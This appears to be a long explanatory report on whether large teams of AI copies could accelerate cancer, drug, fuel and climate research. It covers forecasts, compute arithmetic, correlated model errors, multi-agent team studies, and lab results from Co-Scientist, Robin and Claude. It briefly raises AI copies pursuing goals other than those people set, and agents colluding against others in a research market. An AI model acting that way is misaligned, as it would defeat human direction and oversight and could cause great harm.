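# What teams of human-level AI systems could do for cancer, drug development, life extension, synthetic fuels and climate change

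## The claim, its history and the steps it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Many of the people trying to build AGI expect it to speed up medicine, clean energy and climate work enormously, and much of their hope is based on how many AI systems could work on these problems at once. Raising and educating a new research scientist takes more than twenty years, but a company that has trained one AI model can run as many copies of it as its computers can handle.

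Peter Voss, who heads Aigo.AI, a company working towards AGI, put the claim plainly in a podcast interview, *A Look into the Future with Artificial General Intelligence* (Voss, 2024). He asked listeners to imagine a single AGI that has trained itself to the level of a cancer researcher with a PhD and is then copied a million times. The copies would pursue different ideas, and Voss thinks they would collaborate much better than humans do because egos wouldn't get in the way. If the argument works for cancer, it should also work for new drugs, ageing, synthetic fuels (liquid or gas fuels made from hydrogen and carbon instead of crude oil) and climate change, to the extent that research is what those problems lack.

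In this report, a copy is one running instance of a trained AI model. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as software, databases or laboratory equipment. An AI research team is many copies or agents that divide a research problem and exchange results. Voss contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess. In 2024 he counted language models as narrow too, because they could not learn incrementally and adapt in real time as people do, so his million researchers are not copies of that year's chatbots.

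### From a warning to a forecast

An early popular version of the idea appeared in Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, which warned of the perils of building machines that match and then surpass human intelligence. A reviewer in Scientific American summarized the book's central idea as being that such an AI would either solve all our problems or kill us all, depending on its design. The reviewer thought the second outcome more likely, but also wrote that a transformative AI might arrive within a few decades, perhaps within ten years, and make climate change irrelevant. Both outcomes assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do almost anything.

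Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, made the economic argument in his 2021 essay *The Duplicator*. He asked what would happen to the world economy if a machine could copy people instantly, an idea he borrowed from the comic strip Calvin and Hobbes. He argued that some people have a mix of skill, knowledge and reputation that makes them very hard to replace, and that others want far more of their time than they have. One of his examples is Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Copies of Doudna could explore the ideas and experiments she has no time for. Other copies could take up physics, chemistry or computer science, and all of them could work together.

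The larger effect comes from a feedback loop. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and Karnofsky argues that copying would restore it. He offers a toy economy in which 100 people produce 100 units of goods a year. Every ten units pay for one more copy, and the ideas of the 100 raise productivity by 5%. A year later 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in all, which pays for another eleven copies, and growth keeps accelerating. Karnofsky grants that it is still debated whether the real economy ever followed this pattern. He also concedes in a footnote that ideas may get harder to find, in which case research speeds up only while the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

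Later in the same series, Karnofsky named the AI version PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement." A duplicate of Doudna could do experiments herself if she had a laboratory, but a copied AI model would need people or robots to carry out every experiment.

*Will AI solve medicine?*, by Dattani and Trefethen, quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". He has also suggested that AI could cut ten years of drug discovery to a few weeks, according to the Financial Express. In August 2026 he became DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). He still leads Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's pharmaceutical spin-off, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis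 Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the three-dimensional structures of more than 200 million proteins and earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize in chemistry. It is good evidence that AI can solve a hard problem in biology, but it is a narrow AI, so its success is little evidence of what a team of general ones would do.

### Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has worked out the claim in far more detail than Voss or Hassabis. He dislikes the term AGI, and in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he instead describes "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can work alone for days or weeks, and it can direct experiments by controlling laboratory equipment or telling people what to do. The computers that trained it could then run millions of copies,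 each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Unlike Voss, Amodei expects such a system to resemble today's language models. His powerful AI also outperforms the best living humans, whereas AGI need only match a skilled human, so his forecast doesn't automatically apply to a million researchers who are merely competent.

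Amodei's central prediction is that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a "compressed 21st century". He estimates that biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests to Amodei that a shortage of skill limits progress. Many of these discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. He therefore thinks many more talented researchers might raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. At ten times the present rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei calls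 this a guess, and he lists several things that intelligence cannot speed up, such as processes in living cells. He says powerful AI would also help with energy, but he has not covered fuels or climate in comparable detail.

In July 2026 Amodei told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He attributed this to the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research.

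On 15 August Amodei published a long post on X about public distrust of AI. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that saying AI will cure cancer is by now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", that most people think it deceptive, and that actually curing cancer would win trust. He agreed that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments to show.

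On 10 November, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors ahead of its first sale of shares to the public. In it, Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic reports this prediction alongside the August remark and replies from drug company executives, which range from "not likely" to "complete BS".

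Amodei's view seems to have changed little. In August he said that people had stopped believing the promise, not that it was false. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* reports that he wrote in a post that same month that curing most human disease would be possible in about 5 to 10 years. The dates barely changed either. In 2024 he imagined his whole list of advances complete in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came early, which means between 2031 and 2036, and ten years from November 2026 is also 2036.

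The sentence that investors heard omits the essay's qualifications. In the essay, the 5 to 10 years start only once powerful AI exists, some rare and difficult cancers may persist, and the damage that Alzheimer's has already done may be very hard to undo. Amodei does say in the same video, however, that an "age of miracles" will follow "if we do this right".

### Who gains if people believe it

Amodei explained in 2024 why he had said little about the benefits of AI. He wrote that companies that talk them up can sound like propagandists, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or praising what you have a stake in. By November 2026 the stake was very large. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq nine days after the video came out, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Amodei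 and his six co-founders together owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The banks that ran the sale stood to earn $550 million.

People and companies other than the founders also stand to gain. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and several AI chipmakers, including Nvidia and AMD, bought shares in a private placement alongside the public sale. Drug companies already work with Anthropic's models, and Anthropic has begun looking for drugs itself. Voss and Hassabis each lead a company whose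 value depends on some version of the claim.

Anthropic was more cautious in its prospectus, the legal document that describes a share offering to buyers. It wrote of AI "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease, and warned that it could not assure investors that the expected benefits would come about. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) highlights this warning.

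The forecast may still be right, and Amodei published much the same one two years before the sale, when he had less to gain from it. But a confident forecast from someone with this much money at stake is weak evidence, so it is more useful to examine what would have to happen between the trained model and the cure.

### From copies to cures

Quite a lot would have to happen. The claim needs each of the following to hold:

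1. Somebody has enough computers to run a great many copies at once, and is willing to spend them on this work when other work may pay better.
2. The copies really cooperate. A million copies that share a blind spot, or repeat one another's work, are worth far fewer than a million researchers.
3. More researchers make research go faster. If each discovery has to wait for the one before it, extra minds add little.
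4. Someone carries out the experiments, on real cells, animals, chemicals or machines, at whatever pace those allow.
5. The findings become products that pass their tests, such as a drug that works safely in people or a fuel plant that runs as designed.
6. People use the products widely, which means that somebody has to approve them, make them in quantity and pay for them.
7. The AI research team does what people ask of it, from beginning to end.

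A failure anywhere on the list limits the benefit, however well the rest goes. Even an excellent drug candidate cures no one if nobody tests it or patients cannot get it. For illustration, if each of the seven items had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all seven held would be about 48% (0.9⁷).

That picture is too stark in one respect, because most of these steps can hold partly. A shortage of laboratories, for example, would slow research without stopping it. The slowest step then becomes the bottleneck, which limits the overall pace however fast the other steps become. The bottleneck can differ between goals, since a medicine has to get through human trials, while a synthetic fuel has to compete with oil on price.

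Failing to meet the requirement that the team do what people ask carries a different sort of risk from failing to meet the other six. If millions of copies working at many times human speed pursue something other than what people asked for, the loss could be much greater than going without a cure or an affordable fuel. Barrat wrote about this danger in 2013.

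## How many AI researchers could run at once, and how well they could cooperate

Whether anyone could run Voss's million cancer researchers depends first on computing power. A rough estimate starts with a company's computing power, in operations per second, multiplied by the share that does useful work. Dividing this by the operations a model needs for each token (a word fragment that language models read and write) gives the number of tokens all the copies together can produce each second. Dividing again by the tokens per second that match one person's thinking gives the size of the workforce.

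Suppose a company has 200,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets useful work out of 30% of that capacity. Its model needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and 10 tokens a second equal one human thinker. Then:

- 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 6 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second
- 6 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 1.5 × 10⁸ tokens a second
- 1.5 × 10⁸ ÷ 10 = 15 million human equivalents

These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any particular company. A copy that thinks at ten times human speed counts as ten people, so the 15 million could be 1.5 million copies at that speed.

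Amodei's estimate is similar. He says the computing clusters projected for about 2027 would be large enough to run millions of copies. A million copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed would equal 10 to 100 million people, and elsewhere in the essay he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses.

With ten times as many chips, the estimated workforce would be 150 million, and with a tenth as many it would be 1.5 million. A tenfold change in the operations per token, or in the number of tokens needed to match a person, would also change the estimate tenfold. The useful share can't rise tenfold, but at 100% the workforce would be 50 million and at 3% it would be 1.5 million. If all four inputs are too optimistic by a factor of ten, the workforce would be only 1,500. The least certain input is probably the number of tokens needed to match a person. Someone talking at 150 words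 a minute produces a little over 3 tokens a second, but speech captures little of a scientist's thinking.

Memory is one of several factors that lower this figure. For every token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators compensate by serving many copies with each fetch, but every copy also needs its own working memory for what it has read so far. If each chip had 80 gigabytes, the 200,000 chips would hold 16 million gigabytes, or less than 11 for each of 1.5 million copies, even before storing the model itself. A copy with several long papers in its context can need more than that.

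Current models often write pages of reasoning before they answer, which also lowers the figure. The estimate is based on 10 tokens a second, or 6,000 tokens for ten minutes of a biologist's thought. If a copy needs 60,000 tokens to reach the same conclusion, the workforce falls to 1.5 million.

The chips would also be needed for other work, such as serving customers and training the next model. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If 6% of the chips in the example went to medicine, fuels and climate combined, they would run 900,000 AI researchers.

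The number of AI researchers could also grow. In a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, one commenter objects that Amodei seems to hold the number at about a million for 5 to 10 years, when AI could be building far more and far better computers. This is a fair criticism of any fixed estimate, but the commenter's own numbers assume a vast expansion of energy production by 2035, which would itself require the kind of progress in question.

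Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The worked example is 500 times larger. The comparison is loose because the 30,000 exclude all agents that customers run and aren't human equivalents. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month under human supervision, and did none of it fully autonomously.

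Mint also reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. That is about 33,000 decisions for each of the 30,000 agents, or one every 80 seconds. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. So far, then, Anthropic's pace has about doubled while it has used tens of thousands of agents, and the agents may not account for all of the increase.

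### Why a million copies are not a million minds

Copies of one model share their training, so they have the same knowledge and blind spots, unlike human scientists, who have had different teachers and made different mistakes. Any copy can therefore take over another's work without much explanation. But if a thousand copies agree that a hypothesis is right, their agreement may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

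Statistics makes this precise. Let N copies each estimate the same quantity, with errors of variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two copies' errors. The variance of their average is then

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r].

If r is zero, the variance is σ²/N, so adding copies can make it arbitrarily small, but if r is above zero, the variance never falls below rσ². A very large number of copies therefore gives about the same variance as 1/r independent judges. At r = 0.5, a million copies are equivalent to about two independent judges, and ten copies are equivalent to 1.8. Even at r = 0.01, a million copies are equivalent to only about a hundred.

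The formula applies to copies that judge the same question. A million copies can still read a million different papers between them, but they can't check one another's work as well as a million independent readers could.

The size of r for AI researchers is unknown, but different models make many of the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong answers, so if the models had picked among them at random, about eight would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, so those seven questions are weak evidence by themselves.

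*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives broader support. In one set of test results, two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both missed. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, the figure was over 99%. These were extreme pairs, but more accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong. If that continues, better models will not solve the problem, and mixing models from several companies will help less than hoped.

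These agreement rates are not the r in the formula, and they leave out how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that covers both how often two models fail together and how often their errors match. It samples several answers to each question from each model and pairs one model's answers with the other's. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. The same measure would suit copies of a single model, whose answers can also vary between attempts.

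An experiment can show that all the copies are wrong, which a vote among them cannot do. Shared blind spots do the most harm when the copies choose which experiments to run, because an idea that none of them proposes is never tested.

### Ways to organise a team

A team of copies takes the fewest turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and acting, when its members work separately and combine their results at the end. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this structure with three others. Separate agents took 58% more turns than a single agent. Teams in which the agents debated as equals took 263% more, teams under a central coordinator took 285% more, and a hybrid of the two took 515% more.

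Those teams had at most four agents, and the total reading in a debate grows with roughly the square of the number of agents. If a million copies each read one 100-token message from every other copy, they read 10¹⁴ tokens in a single round. The data centre in the worked example would need almost eight days to process them, and could do no research in that time.

A coordinator avoids this because each worker reports only to it. But no single copy could read a million reports, so the team would need managers of managers. If each manager oversaw ten others, there would be six layers of managers, and each layer would have to summarize what it passes on. Kim and colleagues call the loss of information in such messages part of an unavoidable "coordination tax".

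In a tournament, the copies compare ideas in pairs and drop the losers. A knockout among a million ideas takes 999,999 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about 500 billion. The judges are usually copies of the same model, so an idea can win because it appeals to a bias they share.

Agents can replace most direct messages with a shared record, where each writes its results for all the others to read. Each agent has to keep reading as the record grows, and a false entry can mislead the whole team. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents shared findings through a common forum. They worked for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, about $22.50 per agent-hour, running a million such agents for a year would cost about $197 billion.

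*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate arrangement, a market in which AI agents and human scientists negotiate over laboratory access, data and funding. The paper notes that AI is making hypotheses nearly free while physical tests stay expensive, so without some way to ration tests, the backlog moves to the laboratory. Prices would make agents consider whether an idea is worth the cost of testing it. Participants would also trade data, including negative results, which could save others from repeating failed experiments.

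Voss expects copies to cooperate well because they have no egos. But agents may still work for institutions with different goals, a problem that the market proposal, so far only a design on paper, tries to address. Two identical copies employed by rival drug companies would have good reason to keep secrets from each other. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also warn that some agents could collude at the expense of the rest. A market would also need somebody to write the contracts, assign credit and verify reputations, and prices are hard to set when nobody can reliably predict what a discovery will be worth.

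### Teams against single agents

If a team of ten agents beats one agent, it may be only because the team used ten times as much computing. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) frames the choice more fairly, asking whether a fixed computing budget does more good when used to let one agent think for longer or to run several agents.

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, as single agents and in the four team structures. They used six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. All agents had the same tools and instructions, but single agents got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone. The scores below are average success rates, with each team's change relative to the single agent in brackets.

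| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Coordinator, 63.1% (+81%) | Separate agents (+57%) |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | Debate, 34.7% (+9%) | Separate agents (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Debate, 66.4% (+6%) | Separate agents (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Separate agents, 35.0% (+2%) | Coordinator, 27.8% (−19%) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Separate agents, 44.4% (−15%) |
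| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Separate agents, 17.0% (−70%) |

Overall, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied enormously, and the records of what the agents did help to explain why. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined the findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

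Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and the overhead of coordination remained. Better models could therefore make teams less useful on today's tasks. But a single agent is far from a 45% success rate at curing cancer, so this finding is no reason to expect teams to fail there.

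The study's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance when tested on combinations it was not fitted to, and two of the task sets used only 20 tasks per combination. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the token budgets matched only on average, at about 4,800 per trial, and that it found no enforced limit. Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times under a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams' actual rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

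*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tested a team of nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on something closer to research. Three agents analyse results and propose experiments, and the other six run the experiments on a computer. No coordinator gives orders. The agents criticize proposals on a shared forum before using computing power on them, keep a list of dead ends, and regroup when progress stalls. The study mainly compared the team with Autoresearch, a single agent that repeatedly modifies a program and tests the result.

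On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team's models ranked on average at the 74th percentile of human entries, while the single agent's ranked at the 66th. The standard errors were 6 and 7 points, so the team's overall lead could be due to chance. In drug discovery the team scored 65 and the single agent 46, but in protein engineering both scored 97. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results, in which teams added little when a single agent already did well.

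In another test, both systems tried to improve the training of a small language model. The team reached a given level of performance in 34 experiments and the single agent in 65. When both started from a version that the team had already improved, the team found seven further improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100. The seven cut the error measure by only about 0.5% in total, and one of them was just a re-measurement of the starting point. But the first was a change that the single agent did not propose in any of its 100 experiments. Copies of one model can evidently search more widely when they are organized to pursue different ideas.

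In the best-controlled comparison, the team and the single agent predicted how mutations alter the coronavirus spike protein's binding to human cells. Over three runs each, with equal numbers of experiments, the team's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measured values, compared with 0.809 for the single agent. The gap is modest but much larger than the variation between runs.

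Gao and colleagues also tested the team with parts removed. In a task on communication between cells, agents with no shared record or feedback scored 0.435, while the full team scored 0.924. But in predicting which drugs block a heart channel called hERG, the isolated agents scored 0.853, almost as high as the full team's 0.867. A team that kept its shared record but lost its three analysts scored 0.738, which suggests that a badly organized team can do worse than agents working alone.

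In these comparisons, both sides had the same budget for experiments, but the team used more tokens. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, warns that a system that wins by doing far more thinking has not necessarily found a better method, and that some reported gains vanish once the amount of thinking is equal. This is a serious objection if tokens are the scarce resource, but in most of medicine they aren't. A laboratory that can afford only 50 animal experiments would gladly pay for extra tokens to choose them better. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes counting model calls, computing time, outside tools and expert attention separately, because one cannot stand in for another.

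Teams should therefore help most where the work splits into independent parts and someone can check the results, such as reviewing a large literature or screening many candidate molecules by computer. They should help least where each step depends on the previous result, such as working out a difficult chemical synthesis. Most research projects include both kinds of work.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in building software, the tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and rose after that. Gao and colleagues say that nine agents is not the best number for every task. If small teams remain the most efficient, a million copies would form about 111,000 teams of nine. Those teams would still have to divide up the problem and share their findings, and none of these experiments tested cooperation on anything like that scale.

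## What AI research teams have done so far

Google's AI co-scientist, probably the best-known AI research team in medicine, has only seven kinds of agent and does no laboratory work. A scientist sets the research goal, the agents propose and rank hypotheses, and people choose which ones to test. Google first described the system in 2025 and now calls it Co-Scientist. Nature published the main paper on 19 May 2026 alongside one on Robin, a similar system from the start-up FutureHouse, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026). The versions in these papers used fairly old models. Co-Scientist used Google's Gemini 2.0, and Robin combined OpenAI's o4-mini with Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

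### How Co-Scientist works

Co-Scientist generates ideas, debates them and then evolves the best ones. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the agents' jobs:

1. A supervisor agent breaks the scientist's goal into tasks and shares them out, so that several agents can work at once.
2. A generation agent proposes hypotheses based on published papers and data. A proximity agent groups similar ones, which helps the team to avoid fifty versions of the same idea.
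3. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, as a referee would for a journal.
4. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs and the system stages a debate about which is better.
5. An evolution agent combines and refines the leading hypotheses, and the tournament continues with the new versions.
6. A meta-review agent draws lessons from the debates, passes them back to the others and writes the final proposal.

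The tournament rates hypotheses much as chess federations rate players, with a system called Elo. In the chess version, if A has rating a and B has rating b, A's expected chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

An idea rated 200 points above another therefore has a 76% chance of beating it. Ratings change more after an upset than after an expected result, so a good idea added late can climb quickly, and the ranking agent doesn't have to compare every pair. But all the judges run on Gemini and may share its biases. The system spends most of its computing on checking claims against the literature and databases, which should remove many obvious errors, but it cannot determine whether an untested idea is true.

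### Leukaemia, liver scarring and bacteria

In one early test, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Experts selected the most promising suggestions, and a laboratory tested five drugs. Three of them acted against leukaemia cells in a dish, according to *Agentic AI Brings Bots to the Bench*, from the American Association for Cancer Research. But many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish don't help patients. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how many drugs would have worked if the experts had chosen five unaided.

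A study of liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, did compare Co-Scientist's suggestions with a human's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University and his colleagues asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence, might contribute to the disease. Its hypotheses were fairly general, but it named three targets for drugs to block: the HDAC family of proteins and the individual proteins DNMT1 and BRD4. Peltz reviewed the literature himself and picked two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

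*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of drugs against all five targets. The group grew tiny liver organoids, clumps of liver tissue made from human stem cells, and engineered the collagen-producing cells to glow. They then added each drug together with TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring. Three drugs that block BRD4 prevented scarring at doses that did not harm the cells, and so did vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs. The DNMT1 drug failed and was toxic, and both of Peltz's choices also failed.

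Two of the AI's three targets worked and neither of the human's two did. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If exactly two of the five targets were good, assigning the targets at random would put both on the AI's list 30% of the time (3/5 × 2/4). The result looks stronger if we count drugs, since four of the AI's five worked and neither of the human's two did, but three of those four block the same protein.

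The organoid results may also be misleading. Drugs that block EZH2 had already reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, so unless the difference in results came from the particular drug, either the mice or the organoids are a poor guide to human livers on this point. The researchers added each drug at the same time as the TGFβ, so they tested whether it prevents scars, but a typical patient already has them. The paper's most quotable number, a 91% reduction with vorinostat, refers to changes in how cells package their DNA, not to scarring. The researchers repeated their measurements in several batches, but all the results came from this one team.

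José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent years working out how certain genes move between bacteria, which matters for antibiotic resistance. Before publishing the answer, they tested Co-Scientist on the problem. Penadés explains in Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they gave it the same questions that had guided their own experiments. Co-Scientist proposed the hypothesis that they had reached.

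People had made this discovery first, so Nature Asia is too generous in listing it among the system's discoveries and saying that the system "uncovered key genetic mechanisms behind antimicrobial resistance". The exercise was still a useful test, because the people who set it knew the right answer from their own experiments and the system could not simply look it up. Its main weakness is that people who know an answer may frame the question in a way that points towards it. Earlier publications can also contain most of the clues, and one success doesn't show how often the system would fail on similar questions.

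### Robin and the ageing eye

Robin carried out more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist did in these tests, because it also analysed the laboratory results and used them to choose the next experiments. FutureHouse applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments.

Robin began with a general question about the causes of the disease and settled on phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye swallow and clear away waste. It proposed increasing this process, suggested drugs that might do so and designed a way to test them. Experts judged which of its ideas were feasible, and people carried out the experiments. Robin then analysed the data.

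One of the drugs that worked was ripasudil, which doctors already use for another purpose. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second successful compound, KL001, and describes a follow-up experiment that Robin proposed to find which genes the treatment affected. Robin's analysis of that experiment pointed to greater activity in a gene called ABCA1, which might itself be a drug target. Robin produced all the hypotheses, data analyses and figures in the main text of the paper. The tests included retinal cells taken directly from human donors (Ghareeb 2026, *Robin*), which are a better model of the eye than a long-lived laboratory cell line.

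Robin analyses each dataset several times in separate runs and reports the consensus. The same mistake could occur in several runs, but human analysts also checked the raw data and confirmed Robin's conclusions, according to Clinical Laboratory International (2026). Their check rules out a gross error in the analysis, but it doesn't show whether a second laboratory would get the same data.

According to AACR, FutureHouse estimated that Robin took less than two hours to get from a question to a plan ready for the laboratory, work that would otherwise take more than 300 hours. That would make this stage alone at least 150 times faster. But 300 hours is about seven and a half working weeks, so even if the estimate is right, the time saved is small compared with the many years it takes to turn an idea into a medicine.

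Robin still needed people for more than carrying out experiments. It could not write laboratory protocols precisely enough for someone to follow them directly, and Finch, its data-analysis agent, needed carefully worded instructions from specialists. No one has shown that ripasudil preserves sight in people with this disease, and FutureHouse's researchers say the treatment needs further preclinical tests and clinical trials.

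### Claude's protein binders

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had tried to design protein binders for 15 targets and succeeded for 14. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen molecule, as an antibody does, and many modern drugs work this way. Anthropic published the results itself, but two outside laboratories did the testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic did not use its most capable model, so the results may understate what that model could do.

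Claude designed protein binders for RBX1, a protein with a regulatory role in cells, and 40% of them worked, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. In an earlier public competition, 3.7% of the human entrants' designs worked. Both figures come from Anthropic. If they are right, a laboratory would have to test an average of 27 of the human designs to find one that works, but only two or three of Claude's.

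The comparison with people is loose because the competitors worked earlier and under different conditions, and an open competition attracts entrants of very different ability. Adaptyv Bio, which ran the competition and was one of the testing laboratories, says that a general model plans the campaign and specialised models do much of the protein design. The results are therefore partly due to narrow AI. Adaptyv also sells laboratory testing, so it would benefit if AI systems ordered a lot of it.

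A protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine. It may bind without doing anything useful, and the body may destroy it or react against it. Encouragingly, 12 of Claude's designs for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, bound the human, monkey and mouse versions. Developers have to test a drug in animals before they give it to people, and they learn more from those tests if the drug also binds the animal's version of the target.

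Anthropic also said in June that one of its models had suggested a protein in the bacterium E. coli as a new target for antimicrobial drugs, and that laboratory tests had validated the idea, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In the August report, it said that Claude Opus 5, given only a short prompt, took 23 and 19 minutes to interpret raw data from two standard instruments for identifying chemicals. Chemists do a great deal of this work, and the answers are easy to check.

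### The disputed enzymes

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system has repeats like those of CRISPR, which was itself discovered after someone noticed an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The company had formed a biology group with its own laboratory that spring to see whether general AI models could make such discoveries more systematically.

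Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports these figures and Anthropic's estimate that an experienced scientist could need weeks to months for the same analysis.

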